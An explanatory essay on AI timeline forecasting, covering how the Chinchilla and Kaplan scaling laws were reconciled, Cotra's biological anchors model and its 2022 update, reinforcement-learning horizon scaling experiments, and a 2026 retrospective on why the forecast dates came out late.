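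One method used whole training curves. The researchers trained each size of model four times, for different lengths, and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Another method fixed the compute at nine levels between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP and varied the model size. At each level, very small models did badly because they lacked capacity and very large ones because they saw too little text, so the best size was somewhere in between. Finally, the researchers fitted a formula to the final losses:

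loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. The other two terms are the loss due to limited numbers of parameters (N) and tokens (D). Because the exponents on N and D are similar, a developer does best by increasing both at about the same rate.

The table gives the exponent a, which determines how fast the best model size grows with compute, and the equivalent α.

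| Method | a | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 1.17 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make both the model and the dataset about three times larger.

DeepMind had trained Gopher with about 5.8e23 FLOP. The three methods gave a best model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for that compute budget, so Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another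 collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1%, compared with 54.4% for Gopher, and did worse than Gopher on only four.

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also gave Chinchilla a better optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, and they had only two large runs to compare. But Chinchilla did better on most of their tests, as they had predicted from smaller experiments.

Hoffmann and colleagues found the same proportional scaling on a second collection of web text and on computer code. All of these experiments still involved predicting the next token, so they provide little evidence about the long tasks in Cotra's forecast. The results also curved slightly at the highest compute budgets, which suggested that even the new rule might overestimate the best size for large models.

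Their projections range from 20 to 22 tokens per parameter for every model size from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters. By that standard, OpenAI should have trained GPT-3 on about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as it used. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use of a model may prefer to train a smaller one for much longer, because it costs less to run.

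### Why the 2020 experiments favoured larger models

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually so the model settles by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. When they measured a model partway through, its learning rate was still high and its loss was worse than it would have been in a run designed to stop there. This penalty is greatest for short runs. It makes the best model for a small budget look smaller than it is, so the best size appears to grow faster with budget than it does.

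Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of theirs had more than 500 million. Later work suggests that the small models mattered more than the schedule, because of how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues had left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and each token's position. According to Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, this choice explains most of the difference. They fitted the relation

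total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number of parameters by the 2020 count. A model with N = 1 million has about 5.7 million parameters in total, but a model with N = 1 billion has only about 5% more than that count. Going from the smaller model to the larger one, N increases 1,000 times while the true size increases only about 180 times. Anyone who measures growth by N will therefore think that the best model size rises faster than it does.

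To test this, Pearce and Song took the loss formula from the Chinchilla experiments and simulated 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had used. Counting parameters and compute as Kaplan and colleagues had gave values of a between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the same ones as Kaplan and colleagues. Switching from a single learning-rate schedule to several raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted a decrease.

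Those five models are tiny, but larger experiments support the same conclusion. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Tomer Porian and colleagues first recreated the OpenAI setup and got an exponent close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported for their runs as performed. Kaplan and colleagues had also reported 0.73 after adjusting for a more efficient batch size. Porian and colleagues ranked the uncounted compute first among the causes of the discrepancy, followed by a warm-up period (when the learning rate initially rises) that was too long for small models, and then incomplete tuning of the training settings.

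The case for the correction is therefore strong. The uncounted parameters are a negligible share of a large model, so the fast growth in model size that Kaplan and colleagues measured would have slowed as models grew, and there was no justification for extending it to a network of 3e14 parameters.

Cotra had mostly avoided this mistake, since her 0.8 was close to the overfitting relation rather than the compute-optimal split. But nostalgebraist suspected that the learning-rate schedule had also distorted the small-dataset experiments behind the overfitting relation, because they stopped early and so ended with artificially high losses. That would have made loss appear to fall faster with more data than it really did. Correcting it would lower the data exponent in the denominator of the overfitting ratio and raise the ratio above 0.74, towards the proportional scaling that DeepMind found.

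### How firmly the experiments fix the new exponent

The fitted formula gave a slightly different answer from the other two methods, and its published uncertainty range for a was only 0.454 to 0.455. The range for the fixed-budget method was 0.462 to 0.534, so the ranges did not even overlap. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, partially reconstructed the original data and challenged these ranges. Their new fit, which Pearce and Song call the Epoch AI specification, is

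loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.35 + 2,085 / D^0.37

and it gives a = 0.51, in good agreement with the training-curve and fixed-budget methods.

The small difference between exponents of 0.46 and 0.51 has a growing effect over a long extrapolation. With unrounded constants, the original formula implies that a network of 3e14 parameters should train on about 1e17 tokens, while the corrected one implies about 4e15. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 6e15. A forecaster should use the corrected formula or the simple rule, because the original formula disagrees with the rest of the evidence.

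*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) identified a more general weakness in such fits. If researchers train every model at the same ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data always rise together. Because their exponents are similar, the two terms of the loss formula then shrink at nearly the same rate. Many combinations of constants therefore fit the results equally well but make different predictions for models trained at other ratios.

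Kricheli and colleagues derived a test of whether a set of experiments varies the ratio of tokens to parameters enough. Of 24 published designs, 11 passed. Hoffmann and colleagues' design passed comfortably, since its runs ranged from about 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. In new experiments on about 1,900 small models, fits to runs with more varied combinations of size and data predicted unseen results better in 97.3% of comparisons. However, passing the test does not guarantee precise estimates of the constants, and most of the failed designs missed the target by less than a factor of four. The largest new model also had only 77 million parameters.

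The form of the equation is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) combines the exponents of the Chinchilla formula with the interaction between size and data in Kaplan and colleagues' joint equation. On Farseer, a set of about 1,000 trained models, the combined equation cut the error in extrapolating to other model sizes by about two thirds. When fitted to the full set, it did only slightly better than the Chinchilla formula on the most distant extrapolations, the kind Cotra's forecast depends on.

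For text, an α of about 1 has much better support than 0.8 had in 2020. But the experiments leave the data requirement of a network thousands of times larger than Chinchilla uncertain by at least a factor of several, even if that network learns only to predict text.

### The new data requirement

Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, worked out the first consequence for Cotra's forecast in a comment on nostalgebraist's post about the DeepMind paper. If a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than existing models, raising α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies its training compute by

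100,000^(1 − 0.8) = 10

He thought this would push timelines back by a few years, to the extent that someone relies on the neural network anchors.

A ratio of 100,000 is at the high end. Cotra's central model has about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, for which the same calculation gives a factor of 4.4. But Hilton's method also assumes that existing models had received the right amount of data, and DeepMind had just shown that they had not. Using 20 tokens per parameter corrects both errors:

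20 × 3e14 = 6e15 data points

This is about nine times the 6.5e14 that Cotra's worked example implies with K = 1,700. Her published medians suggest a much lower K, so the change to her actual forecast is probably larger. If K is chosen to match GPT-3, her rule gives 1.2e14 data points, and the new figure is about 50 times higher. Most of that increase comes from correcting the amount of data for GPT-3 itself (a factor of 12), and the rest comes from the steeper exponent (a factor of 4.4).

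At the rates of progress Cotra assumed, a ninefold increase in required compute delays a neural network anchor by two to three years if training spending is still growing quickly, and by three to four years if spending has reached its limit. A fiftyfold increase delays it by four to five years in the first case and six to eight in the second.

The effect on the full forecast is smaller because Cotra's broad distribution for α already allowed for proportional growth. For that reason, nostalgebraist came to see the Chinchilla result as less relevant, although centring the distribution on 1 would still raise the estimate.

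Finding enough data is a more practical difficulty. One commenter on Cotra's later update cited an estimate by nostalgebraist that about 3.2 trillion tokens of text were publicly available for training. Under the new rule, a text model with 3e14 parameters would need almost 2,000 times as much. The commenter noted that developers could accept a less efficient split, with more compute and less data, or use audio, video and human feedback. Another commenter expected researchers to make large gains in data efficiency within two years, because data had only just become the bottleneck. These replies are reasonable, but each makes the Chinchilla rule a less reliable guide to how a developer would train such a model.

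### Why a more efficient method lengthened the forecast

The Chinchilla result let developers reach a given level of performance with less compute. Daniel Kokotajlo therefore suggested to Hilton that the result should shorten timelines overall, despite the higher exponent.

nostalgebraist agreed that the discovery should bring transformative AI closer in reality, unless a shortage of data got in the way. But it makes Cotra's estimate later, because her parameter count comes from the amount of computation the brain performs. Her method asks when somebody can afford to train a model that is expensive enough to run, and does not take into account that models of every size are getting better. If researchers discover that a model of that fixed size benefits from more data, the estimated cost of training it goes up.

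Hilton replied that the discovery should shorten timelines only if it amounted to several years of progress beyond what people had already expected, and he didn't think it came close. The fitted formulas support him, at least at the scale of GPT-3. They imply that a developer who split compute optimally between model size and training data could match GPT-3's loss with roughly 40% to 60% less compute. Cotra expected growth in spending and improvements in hardware and algorithms to produce a combined gain of that size in about six months to a year. Her forecast also already assumed that better algorithms would keep reducing the compute required, so treating the whole gain as a surprise would count some of it twice.

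Kokotajlo proposed resolving the conflict by lowering the estimated number of parameters. With α = 1, training compute in Cotra's model is proportional to the square of F, so a model about seven times smaller would cancel the fiftyfold increase in data.

Whether a smaller number is justified depends on what the brain is evidence for. If it indicates a particular loss to reach, the forecast should shorten, because a better split of compute between parameters and data reaches that loss with less compute. Cotra's method instead assumes that transformative AI needs a network as large as the brain, trained about as well as possible for its size, so the forecast should lengthen. One commenter on her update defended this approach on the assumption that the brain itself was trained roughly optimally.

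That assumption is doubtful. Another commenter, building on a remark by Rohin Shah, pointed out that an animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, and both are close to impossible. Animals may therefore have evolved much larger brains than would be optimal if data were easy to get. If so, an artificial network trained on far more data could match a person while using many fewer parameters. In 2020, Kokotajlo had made a similar point about childhood, and the Chinchilla result strengthened it by showing how much a small model can gain from extra data.

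One reader replied that the larger of two equally capable networks would still learn faster from new data, and that fast learning matters most for general intelligence. Another reply is that people choose what to study and learn from carefully selected material in a sensible order, whereas Chinchilla's training text was not ordered this way. The brain may therefore use its data far better than the DeepMind formula would predict, in which case the formula cannot show which smaller network would match the brain.

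In a separate discussion in 2022, a participant argued that forecasters should also allow for future discoveries. The argument relies on conservation of expected evidence, the principle that if you can predict which way future evidence will move your estimate on average, you should move it now. Chinchilla had shown that smaller models could do more than people thought, and more such results were likely, so the participant concluded that "the exponent" should probably come down. This exponent seems to be the 16 in Cotra's 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, not α, which the DeepMind result had raised.

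The principle is sound, and it favours a smaller model than the fixed one in Cotra's calculation. But her forecast already includes a steady trend in algorithmic efficiency. Only improvements beyond that trend, or a belief that the starting estimate was too high, would justify lowering F as well.

### Cotra's update of August 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

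| Probability of transformative AI | 2020 view | 2022 view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | By about 2032 | By about 2026 |
| 50% | By about 2050 | By about 2040 |
| 60% | By about 2064 | By about 2050 |

These were rough personal judgements that Cotra expected to keep changing. Readers noticed that the judgements implied a chance of almost 4% a year between 2036 and 2040, then only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra answered that spending on training was growing quickly from a low base and could not do so indefinitely, so it made sense for the yearly chance to be high for a period and then fall. A reader replied that nobody could be sure the slowdown would come right around 2040, and that accounting for this uncertainty would make the drop more gradual.

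The most important change was a lower standard for a transformative model. In 2020, Cotra had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought automating most machine learning research and engineering might be enough, because systems that sped up AI development several times over would soon produce better systems, which could then automate the rest of science. One field should be easier to automate than all of them, so she lowered her estimates of both model size and effective horizon length.

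She had expected long horizons mainly because of the argument that a transformative model would need meta-learning. She now doubted that the first transformative models would need it, though she had seen little evidence since 2020 that this kind of training took less compute than she had thought. AI development offers plenty of code to learn from, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, unlike the thinking behind a biology experiment. A model that learned slowly could therefore become very good at AI development through short-horizon training, and more efficient learners could come later.

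One reader objected that human labour might not be what limits AI research. Much of the recent progress on benchmarks had come from applying fairly simple methods with enormous amounts of compute, and automating the researchers would not supply more compute. If that is right, a model that meets Cotra's lower standard would speed up progress less than she assumed, and the argument for shorter horizons is somewhat weaker.

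Cotra also gave significant weight to a new anchor, "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one subjective second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for her original short-horizon anchor. Its training could include reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, as long as the reinforcement learning needed far less data.

With 6e15 data points, her formula gives the new anchor

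1e16 × 1 × 6e15 = 6e31 FLOP

which is six times her original short-horizon median. The shorter horizon alone therefore does not make up for the extra data. The larger saving comes from moving weight away from the medium-horizon anchor, since a horizon of one second requires about 30,000 times less compute than one of 8.8 hours.

Cotra accepted the correction to α, writing that data should scale in proportion to parameters and not with an exponent of 0.8. She listed this among her reasons for longer timelines, along with the slow commercial use of language models, but considered the reasons for shorter timelines much stronger overall. Like nostalgebraist, she explained that the result raises the data requirement in a method that fixes the size of the model. She presented no new run of her model with α = 1, and her new median does not come from one.

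Those reasons included faster growth in research investment, the continued success of larger models, and surprisingly rapid progress on some benchmarks. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting this almost exactly offsets the ninefold increase in data over her worked example, but only about a fifth of the increase over a rule matched to GPT-3.

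## Tests of the horizon assumption in 2023

When Cotra called in 2021 for research on the effective horizon length, nobody had studied it directly. A commenter in the forum discussion *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* explained that existing reinforcement learning experiments usually took a game of a given length and measured how performance improved with the number of episodes. These experiments did not show how much harder a longer version of the same game would be to learn.

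Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, varied the horizon of a simple task and discussed what their results meant for Cotra's forecast. They found that the amount of training grows with the horizon, but not proportionally. Epoch AI also examined the question that year and doubted that anyone could estimate horizons well enough to use them in a forecast.

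### Measuring performance by compute

Scaling laws for language models describe the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually measure the average return (the average total reward per episode), which can rise very unevenly. In StarPilot, for example, a spaceship earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. A model needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20.

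Hilton and colleagues therefore measured performance in units of compute. They defined a model's "intrinsic performance" as the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to the same average return. If the least compute needed to average 10 points is 1e15 FLOP, every model in the family that averages 10 points has an intrinsic performance of 1e15 FLOP, even if its own training took far more.

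This definition makes the best achievable performance proportional to compute automatically, so that relationship is not a finding. The researchers could still test how performance depends on model size and experience, and their results fitted an equation of the same form as Kaplan and colleagues' joint equation:

1 / I^β = (A / N)^p + (B / E)^q

Here, I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions, each one step of observing and acting. The other letters are positive constants. If a developer always chooses the best model size for the compute budget, E grows as N^(p/q), so p/q corresponds to Cotra's α.

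The experiments covered three kinds of task.

| Task | Model sizes (parameters) | Interactions in training |
|---|---|---|
| Three Procgen video games (CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot), each with an easy and a hard mode | 19,000 to 10 million | 200 million |
| One-on-one Dota 2 | 512 to 134 million | 14 to 83 billion |
| Labelling handwritten digits | 62,000 to 32 million | 34 million |

The digit task let the researchers set the horizon themselves. At each step, the model saw a random digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, and got a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. Its answer had no effect on later digits, so an ideal learner would use each reward to judge only the answer that earned it. The researchers made the training algorithm credit each answer with later rewards as well, discounted by

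γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

where h is the horizon in steps. With h = 1, γ is zero and only the immediate reward counts. They tested horizons up to h = 256, for which γ is about 0.992.

### Similar exponents, very different amounts of training

In every task, the best model size grew as a power of compute. The table also gives the equivalent α. The Procgen figures are for models that the researchers enlarged by widening them.

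| Task | Exponent for model size | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen | 0.40 to 0.65 | 1.5 to 0.5 |
| Digits | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.5 to 0.25 |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Language, Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Cotra's 2020 median | 0.56 | 0.8 |

Hilton and colleagues concluded that the exponents for reinforcement learning are in a similar range to those for language and images. This supports Cotra's decision to apply one kind of rule to both, but the range is too wide to help her choose a value. Going from GPT-3's size to 3e14 parameters multiplies the data requirement by about 6 if α is 0.25 and by about 70,000 if α is 1.5.

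Some of the spread probably comes from measurement error. Like Kaplan and colleagues, the researchers used snapshots from long training runs instead of a separate run for each compute budget. They thought careful enough measurement might show a model-size exponent of around 0.5 in every domain, but considered their own results inconclusive.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind made more careful measurements in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They tuned the learning rate and batch size for different compute budgets and trained separate models for each budget. Measuring model size by the computation per frame, they got exponents of 0.44 for StarPilot and 0.43 for Craftax, a survival game. Hilton and colleagues had got 0.65 and 0.54 for the easy and hard modes of StarPilot. The new values correspond to an α of about 1.3, which is slightly above proportional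 scaling (α = 1). Most of the 2023 results were below 1 and further from it.

The Craftax results also led Zheng and colleagues to suggest that a single scaling law may not apply to all reinforcement learning tasks. At one point, a smaller model became better than a larger one as the compute budget increased. They thought the model might have stopped fighting enemies once it learned to enter a dungeon, which gave more reward. Since it would be replacing one skill with another, it would not need extra capacity, and a smaller model could see more data for the same compute.

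The training needed at a given model size varied far more between tasks than the exponents suggest. The exponents for Dota 2 and for digits with h = 1 are nearly the same, but Hilton and colleagues found that a model of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task to use compute efficiently. In their fitted formulas, this is a ratio of compute. Measured in interactions, the ratio is about 6,000 to 7,000 for models with 100,000 to 1 million parameters, because each interaction in the digit task took about three times as many operations per parameter. By comparison, earlier work on generative models had found that small images require about 20 times as much training as language.

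In Cotra's formula, such a difference belongs in K or H. The result supports her view that tasks can have similar exponents and still require very different amounts of experience. It does not show that the horizon causes the difference, because Dota 2 also differs from labelling digits in almost every other way.

Hilton and colleagues also found a possible source of error in how Cotra measured model size. When they made Procgen models deeper instead of wider, the best number of parameters for a given budget was much lower. Most of the gap disappeared when they measured size by FLOP per run of the network. They suggested using that measure to compare networks that perform very different numbers of operations per parameter. A forecaster using it could avoid part of Cotra's conversion from the brain's computation to a parameter count, but would need a rule for estimating training data that was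 fitted to the new measure.

### A fixed part and a part that grows with the horizon

The digit task isolates one effect of a longer horizon, the greater difficulty of telling which action earned a reward. If the model labels a digit correctly and then gets several later ones wrong by chance, a long horizon makes the algorithm count those mistakes against the correct answer. These errors in assigning credit cancel out over many examples, but each example becomes a less reliable guide to how the parameters should change.

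The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, and an algorithm has to estimate it from a limited batch of examples. The variance of that estimate has two sources. One is the task itself, since the model sees only a random sample of digits and answers. The other is the noise from unrelated later rewards. If one reward has variance v, the next reward contributes γ²v to the noise, the one after that γ⁴v, and so on. The total is

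γ²v / (1 − γ²) = (v/4) × (h + 1/h − 2)

This is zero when h = 1 and grows almost in proportion to h when h is large, so the variance of the gradient is roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

If the variance doubles, a batch with twice as many examples makes the estimate as reliable as before. The number of interactions needed to reach a given performance should therefore follow the same pattern:

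interactions = fixed part + (cost per step of horizon × h)

This is an affine function, a straight line that need not pass through zero. Hilton and colleagues tested it by counting how many interactions models of each size took to label 99% of the training digits correctly. The counts closely followed straight lines, although the fit was worse for larger models and short horizons. At very short horizons, lengthening the horizon reduced the number of interactions needed. The researchers suspected that a poorly chosen training setting had caused this.

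Suppose a task requires 1 million interactions whatever the horizon, plus 10,000 for each step of horizon. The last column shows what a forecaster would predict by measuring the one-step version and multiplying by the horizon.

| Horizon (steps) | Interactions needed | Simple multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 1.1 million | 10.1 million |
| 100 | 2 million | 101 million |
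| 1,000 | 11 million | 1.01 billion |
| 10,000 | 101 million | 10.1 billion |

Multiplication overestimates the requirement at 100 steps by a factor of about 50, because it also multiplies the fixed part, which the model needs only once. At long horizons the fixed part hardly matters, so the two methods give similar growth rates. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps increases the true requirement about 9 times, compared with 10 times under multiplication. The overestimate levels off at a factor of about 100, because the forecaster started from a task in which nearly all the training was for the fixed part. To get the right answer by multiplication, the forecaster would have to start from a task whose horizon is already long.

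This matters for Cotra's estimate because she derived K from language models, which get feedback on every token, and then multiplied by horizons of up to 32 years. Suppose the fixed part for a transformative task equals the amount a one-day horizon would add. The medium-horizon median of 8.8 hours would then require only about 1.4 times as much experience as the short-horizon median of 32 seconds, instead of 1,000 times as much. The long-horizon median of one year would require about 370 times as much, instead of a million times. Nobody has measured the fixed part for such a task, so these figures only illustrate its possible effect.

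In the digit experiments, a large part of the training compute did not depend on the horizon. According to the fitted formulas, raising the horizon from 1 to 256 steps multiplied the compute at which a given model size was best by only about 2 to 5, depending on the size.

The result is a reason not to use a task's duration as its H, as Cotra did when she based her ranges on the lengths of games, projects and animal lifetimes. It does not contradict her definition of H, which covers sparse rewards and noise as well as delay. Hilton and colleagues described her effective horizon length as a quantity that scales linearly with data requirements, so the proportionality between H and data is true by definition.

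The result also partly supports Cotra's prediction that the relationship would be linear in clean, artificial cases. The digit task is such a case, and the relationship was close to linear but with a constant added.

The argument implies that once the horizon is long enough, increasing it further raises the compute for every model size by the same factor and leaves the exponent unchanged. The measured exponent, however, fell from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256. Hilton and colleagues thought the values for long horizons were probably too low, because the larger models had not trained long enough to use their compute efficiently. The claim that the horizon affects the coefficient but not the exponent therefore depends more on the theory than on the measurements.

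### What the digit task leaves out

The researchers' argument assumes that each step is independent of the others. In most real tasks, an action changes what happens next, so later rewards contain information as well as noise. A model labelling digits also never has to explore, because it can learn from whatever digits appear.

Another important difference is that the digit task gives a reward at every step, whatever the horizon, so lengthening h makes the rewards harder to interpret but not rarer. By contrast, someone who runs a company for a year may get only one clear result, at the end. A model that almost never succeeds at a task has almost nothing to learn from.

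Experiments on language models suggest that the compute needed for training can rise far more than proportionally as rewards become rarer. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined school maths problems into chains in which each answer was needed for the next problem, and rewarded a model with 3 billion parameters only for the final answer. Before this training, the model solved 83% of single problems but only 35% of two-problem chains and less than 4% of five-problem chains. Training only on five-problem chains produced no improvement on long chains. Starting with single problems and gradually lengthening the chains raised accuracy on five-problem chains to almost 10%.

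Motwani and colleagues calculated that the number of examples needed for direct training on long chains grows exponentially with chain length. A model that solves each step 80% of the time, for example, completes a 50-step chain about once in 70,000 attempts. With the gradual approach, the number of examples grows only polynomially, as a fixed power of the length. The same long task can therefore require an extremely large or a fairly small amount of training, depending on how a developer trains the model.

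With some algorithms, a long horizon may limit what a model learns however much data it gets. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained models on recordings of simulated robots with up to a billion steps, 1,000 times more than usual. None of the four standard methods they tested could solve all four tasks, and larger networks did not fix this. One reason is that many algorithms of this kind learn to predict future rewards from their own later predictions, so errors accumulate over a long task. Methods that shortened the horizon did much better.

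Theoretical work on language agents has not settled on one relationship between the horizon and noise either. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) derives an upper limit on gradient noise that grows in proportion to the horizon, if the total reward for a task is bounded and the gradient does not shrink. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the variance in an action's final reward can grow exponentially with the horizon. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to actions, concludes that the horizon alone does not determine the variance, which also depends on the model's possible actions, the situations it encounters and the training method.

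Hilton and colleagues acknowledged most of these gaps. They had not studied exploration, sparse rewards or curricula (sequences of progressively harder tasks), and did not know whether the fixed part is negligible for any realistic tasks. They also warned against conclusions that depend on their exact constants, because they had not fully tuned the training settings and the learning curves were noisy.

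They speculated that the relevant horizon is how long rewards take to arrive for the actions a model is currently learning. On this view, the discount rate sets only an upper limit on the horizon, which may lengthen during training because a model can learn skills with quick feedback first and skills with slower feedback later. This would favour shorter average horizons than a task's full duration suggests, but the digit task could not test the idea because the model learns only one skill.

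When a reader asked whether the results should raise or lower estimates for the long-horizon anchor, Hilton replied that it depends on what the reader had expected. Someone who expected the number of samples to be proportional to the horizon should lower their estimate, because part of that number doesn't depend on the horizon. But the experiments left out sparse rewards, which might raise the estimate again. He also thought the results might justify more weight on the neural network anchors, since they confirmed that reinforcement learning follows power laws and that the multiplier varies a lot between tasks. That extra weight could move the forecast in either direction, depending on which anchors it came from.

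### Epoch's investigation

Epoch's investigation considered a more general version of Cotra's assumption, called the horizon length hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model's size and the horizon of its task together determine the training compute, with the same scaling exponent for every task. For example, balancing a pole on one's hand gives feedback in less than a second, so its horizon could be up to eight orders of magnitude shorter than that of running a company. If the hypothesis is right, the training compute would differ correspondingly.

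The author found some theoretical support for the assumption. Besides the learning theory behind Cotra's prior, several models of neural network scaling imply an exponent of 1, and researchers have proved that exponent for some very simple networks. The author also cited a version of the gradient-variance argument that omits Hilton and colleagues' fixed part, so the number of samples grows in proportion to the horizon. However, other theoretical analyses give different results.

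The experimental evidence was much less consistent. The author collected scaling exponents from many published studies, which varied so widely that one reader took the plausible range to be 0.3 to 1.6. He did not think this refuted the hypothesis, because he thought many of the measurements were probably wrong. He suspected that OpenAI's experiments on images and other data were flawed, as its language experiments had been, and he considered Hoffmann and colleagues' measurement the most careful. So he still gave more than 50% credence to an exponent of 1.

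The horizon remains hard to estimate. One approach is to train models of different sizes on the task and fit a scaling law, but that takes many well-tuned experiments and works only for training methods that already exist. The author saw little hope of measuring horizons accurately enough for a forecast if some of the best-equipped research teams had measured scaling exponents incorrectly.

In the digit experiments, the compute required for horizons of 1 and 256 steps differed by a factor of 2 to 5. Extending the fitted lines to Cotra's 3e14 parameters increases that factor to about 1,000. Almost all of the increase comes from the gap between the fitted exponents, which Hilton and colleagues did not trust.

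The other approach is to reason about how long a task's feedback loops are. The author thought this would probably overestimate the compute, because someone learning to run a company gets a lot of useful feedback long before the company's results are known. But nobody knew how to divide such a job into shorter tasks or how much each one mattered.

The hypothesis also assumes that developers train a model directly on the final task. Cotra had recognised that they can instead do most of the training on short tasks, through a curriculum or transfer learning (reusing what a model learned from a different task). Applying the final task's horizon to all the data would then overestimate the compute.

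To deal with this, the author suggested estimating compute separately for each phase of training. A language model first learns to predict text, with a horizon of one token, and later learns from human ratings of its answers, which arguably has a longer horizon. Suppose a model with 3e14 parameters first trains on 6e15 data points that last one subjective second each. A second phase with a billion attempts at a day-long task would add about 1.4% to the compute used in the first phase. But if the second phase needed as many attempts as the first phase had data points, total compute would be about 86,000 times that of the first phase alone. The saving therefore depends on how many long attempts the model still needs. The author had not tested the method.

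The author described the conclusion as weak and published it partly to get feedback. He thought the hypothesis might still be useful qualitatively, but that trying to improve on Cotra's broad distribution over horizons was probably not worth the effort. If anything, he would give more weight to short horizons, because researchers had already turned many long tasks into short learning problems. His examples were expert iteration, in which a model learns to imitate the results of its own slower search, and training language models on text.

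## The calculation against the record of 2024 to 2026

By early 2026 few forecasters still defended a median date near 2050. In his February 2026 review of the biological anchors report, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, said current forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He judged that most of Cotra's premises had held up but that her date was about 20 years too late. If he is right about why her date was too late, the scaling step contributed little to the error.

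### Why the date came out late

Alexander blames algorithmic progress. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected better algorithms to make each unit of compute about 1.3 times as productive every year. Epoch AI estimates that the figure for 2020 to 2025 was about 3 times a year.

The other inputs were much more accurate. Cotra had forecast a $1 billion training run in 2025, which would buy about 4e26 FLOP at her prices. The first model in Epoch AI's data with estimated training compute above 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

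Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which implies that the requirement halved every 16 months, or fell 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative tasks, because researchers can't optimize directly for a task no model has been trained to do, as they can for a narrow benchmark. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

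Alexander attributes the error to the choice of benchmark. Later research found that measured progress varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Even without Cotra's adjustment, her source would have given a rate well below 3.

An error in an annual rate compounds. The gap between 1.3 and 3 is a factor of 2.3 in the first year, 65 after five years and more than 4,000 after ten. After a little over eight years, it equals the thousandfold difference in H between Cotra's short and medium anchors. Cotra also treated this rate with less care than the scaling step. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that her model used single values for algorithmic progress and computing prices where it should have used distributions. This made the forecast overconfident about the inputs that turned out to matter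 most.

### Whether the horizon anchors mattered

Alexander thinks the choice of horizon made little difference, for two reasons. First, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date. Second, the forecast spans about twelve orders of magnitude of compute, and he thinks the gaps between horizons are small by comparison.

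The table tests the second reason. It shows how many years it would take to cover various distances if effective compute grew at a constant rate from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in 2020, ignoring any limit on spending.

| Growth per year | A factor of 1,000 | To the short-horizon median (1e31) | To the medium-horizon median (3e34) | To the long-horizon median (1e38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 7.5 years | 19 years | 28 years | 36 years |
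| 3.6 times | 5.4 years | 14 years | 20 years | 26 years |
| 10.7 times | 2.9 years | 7 years | 11 years | 14 years |

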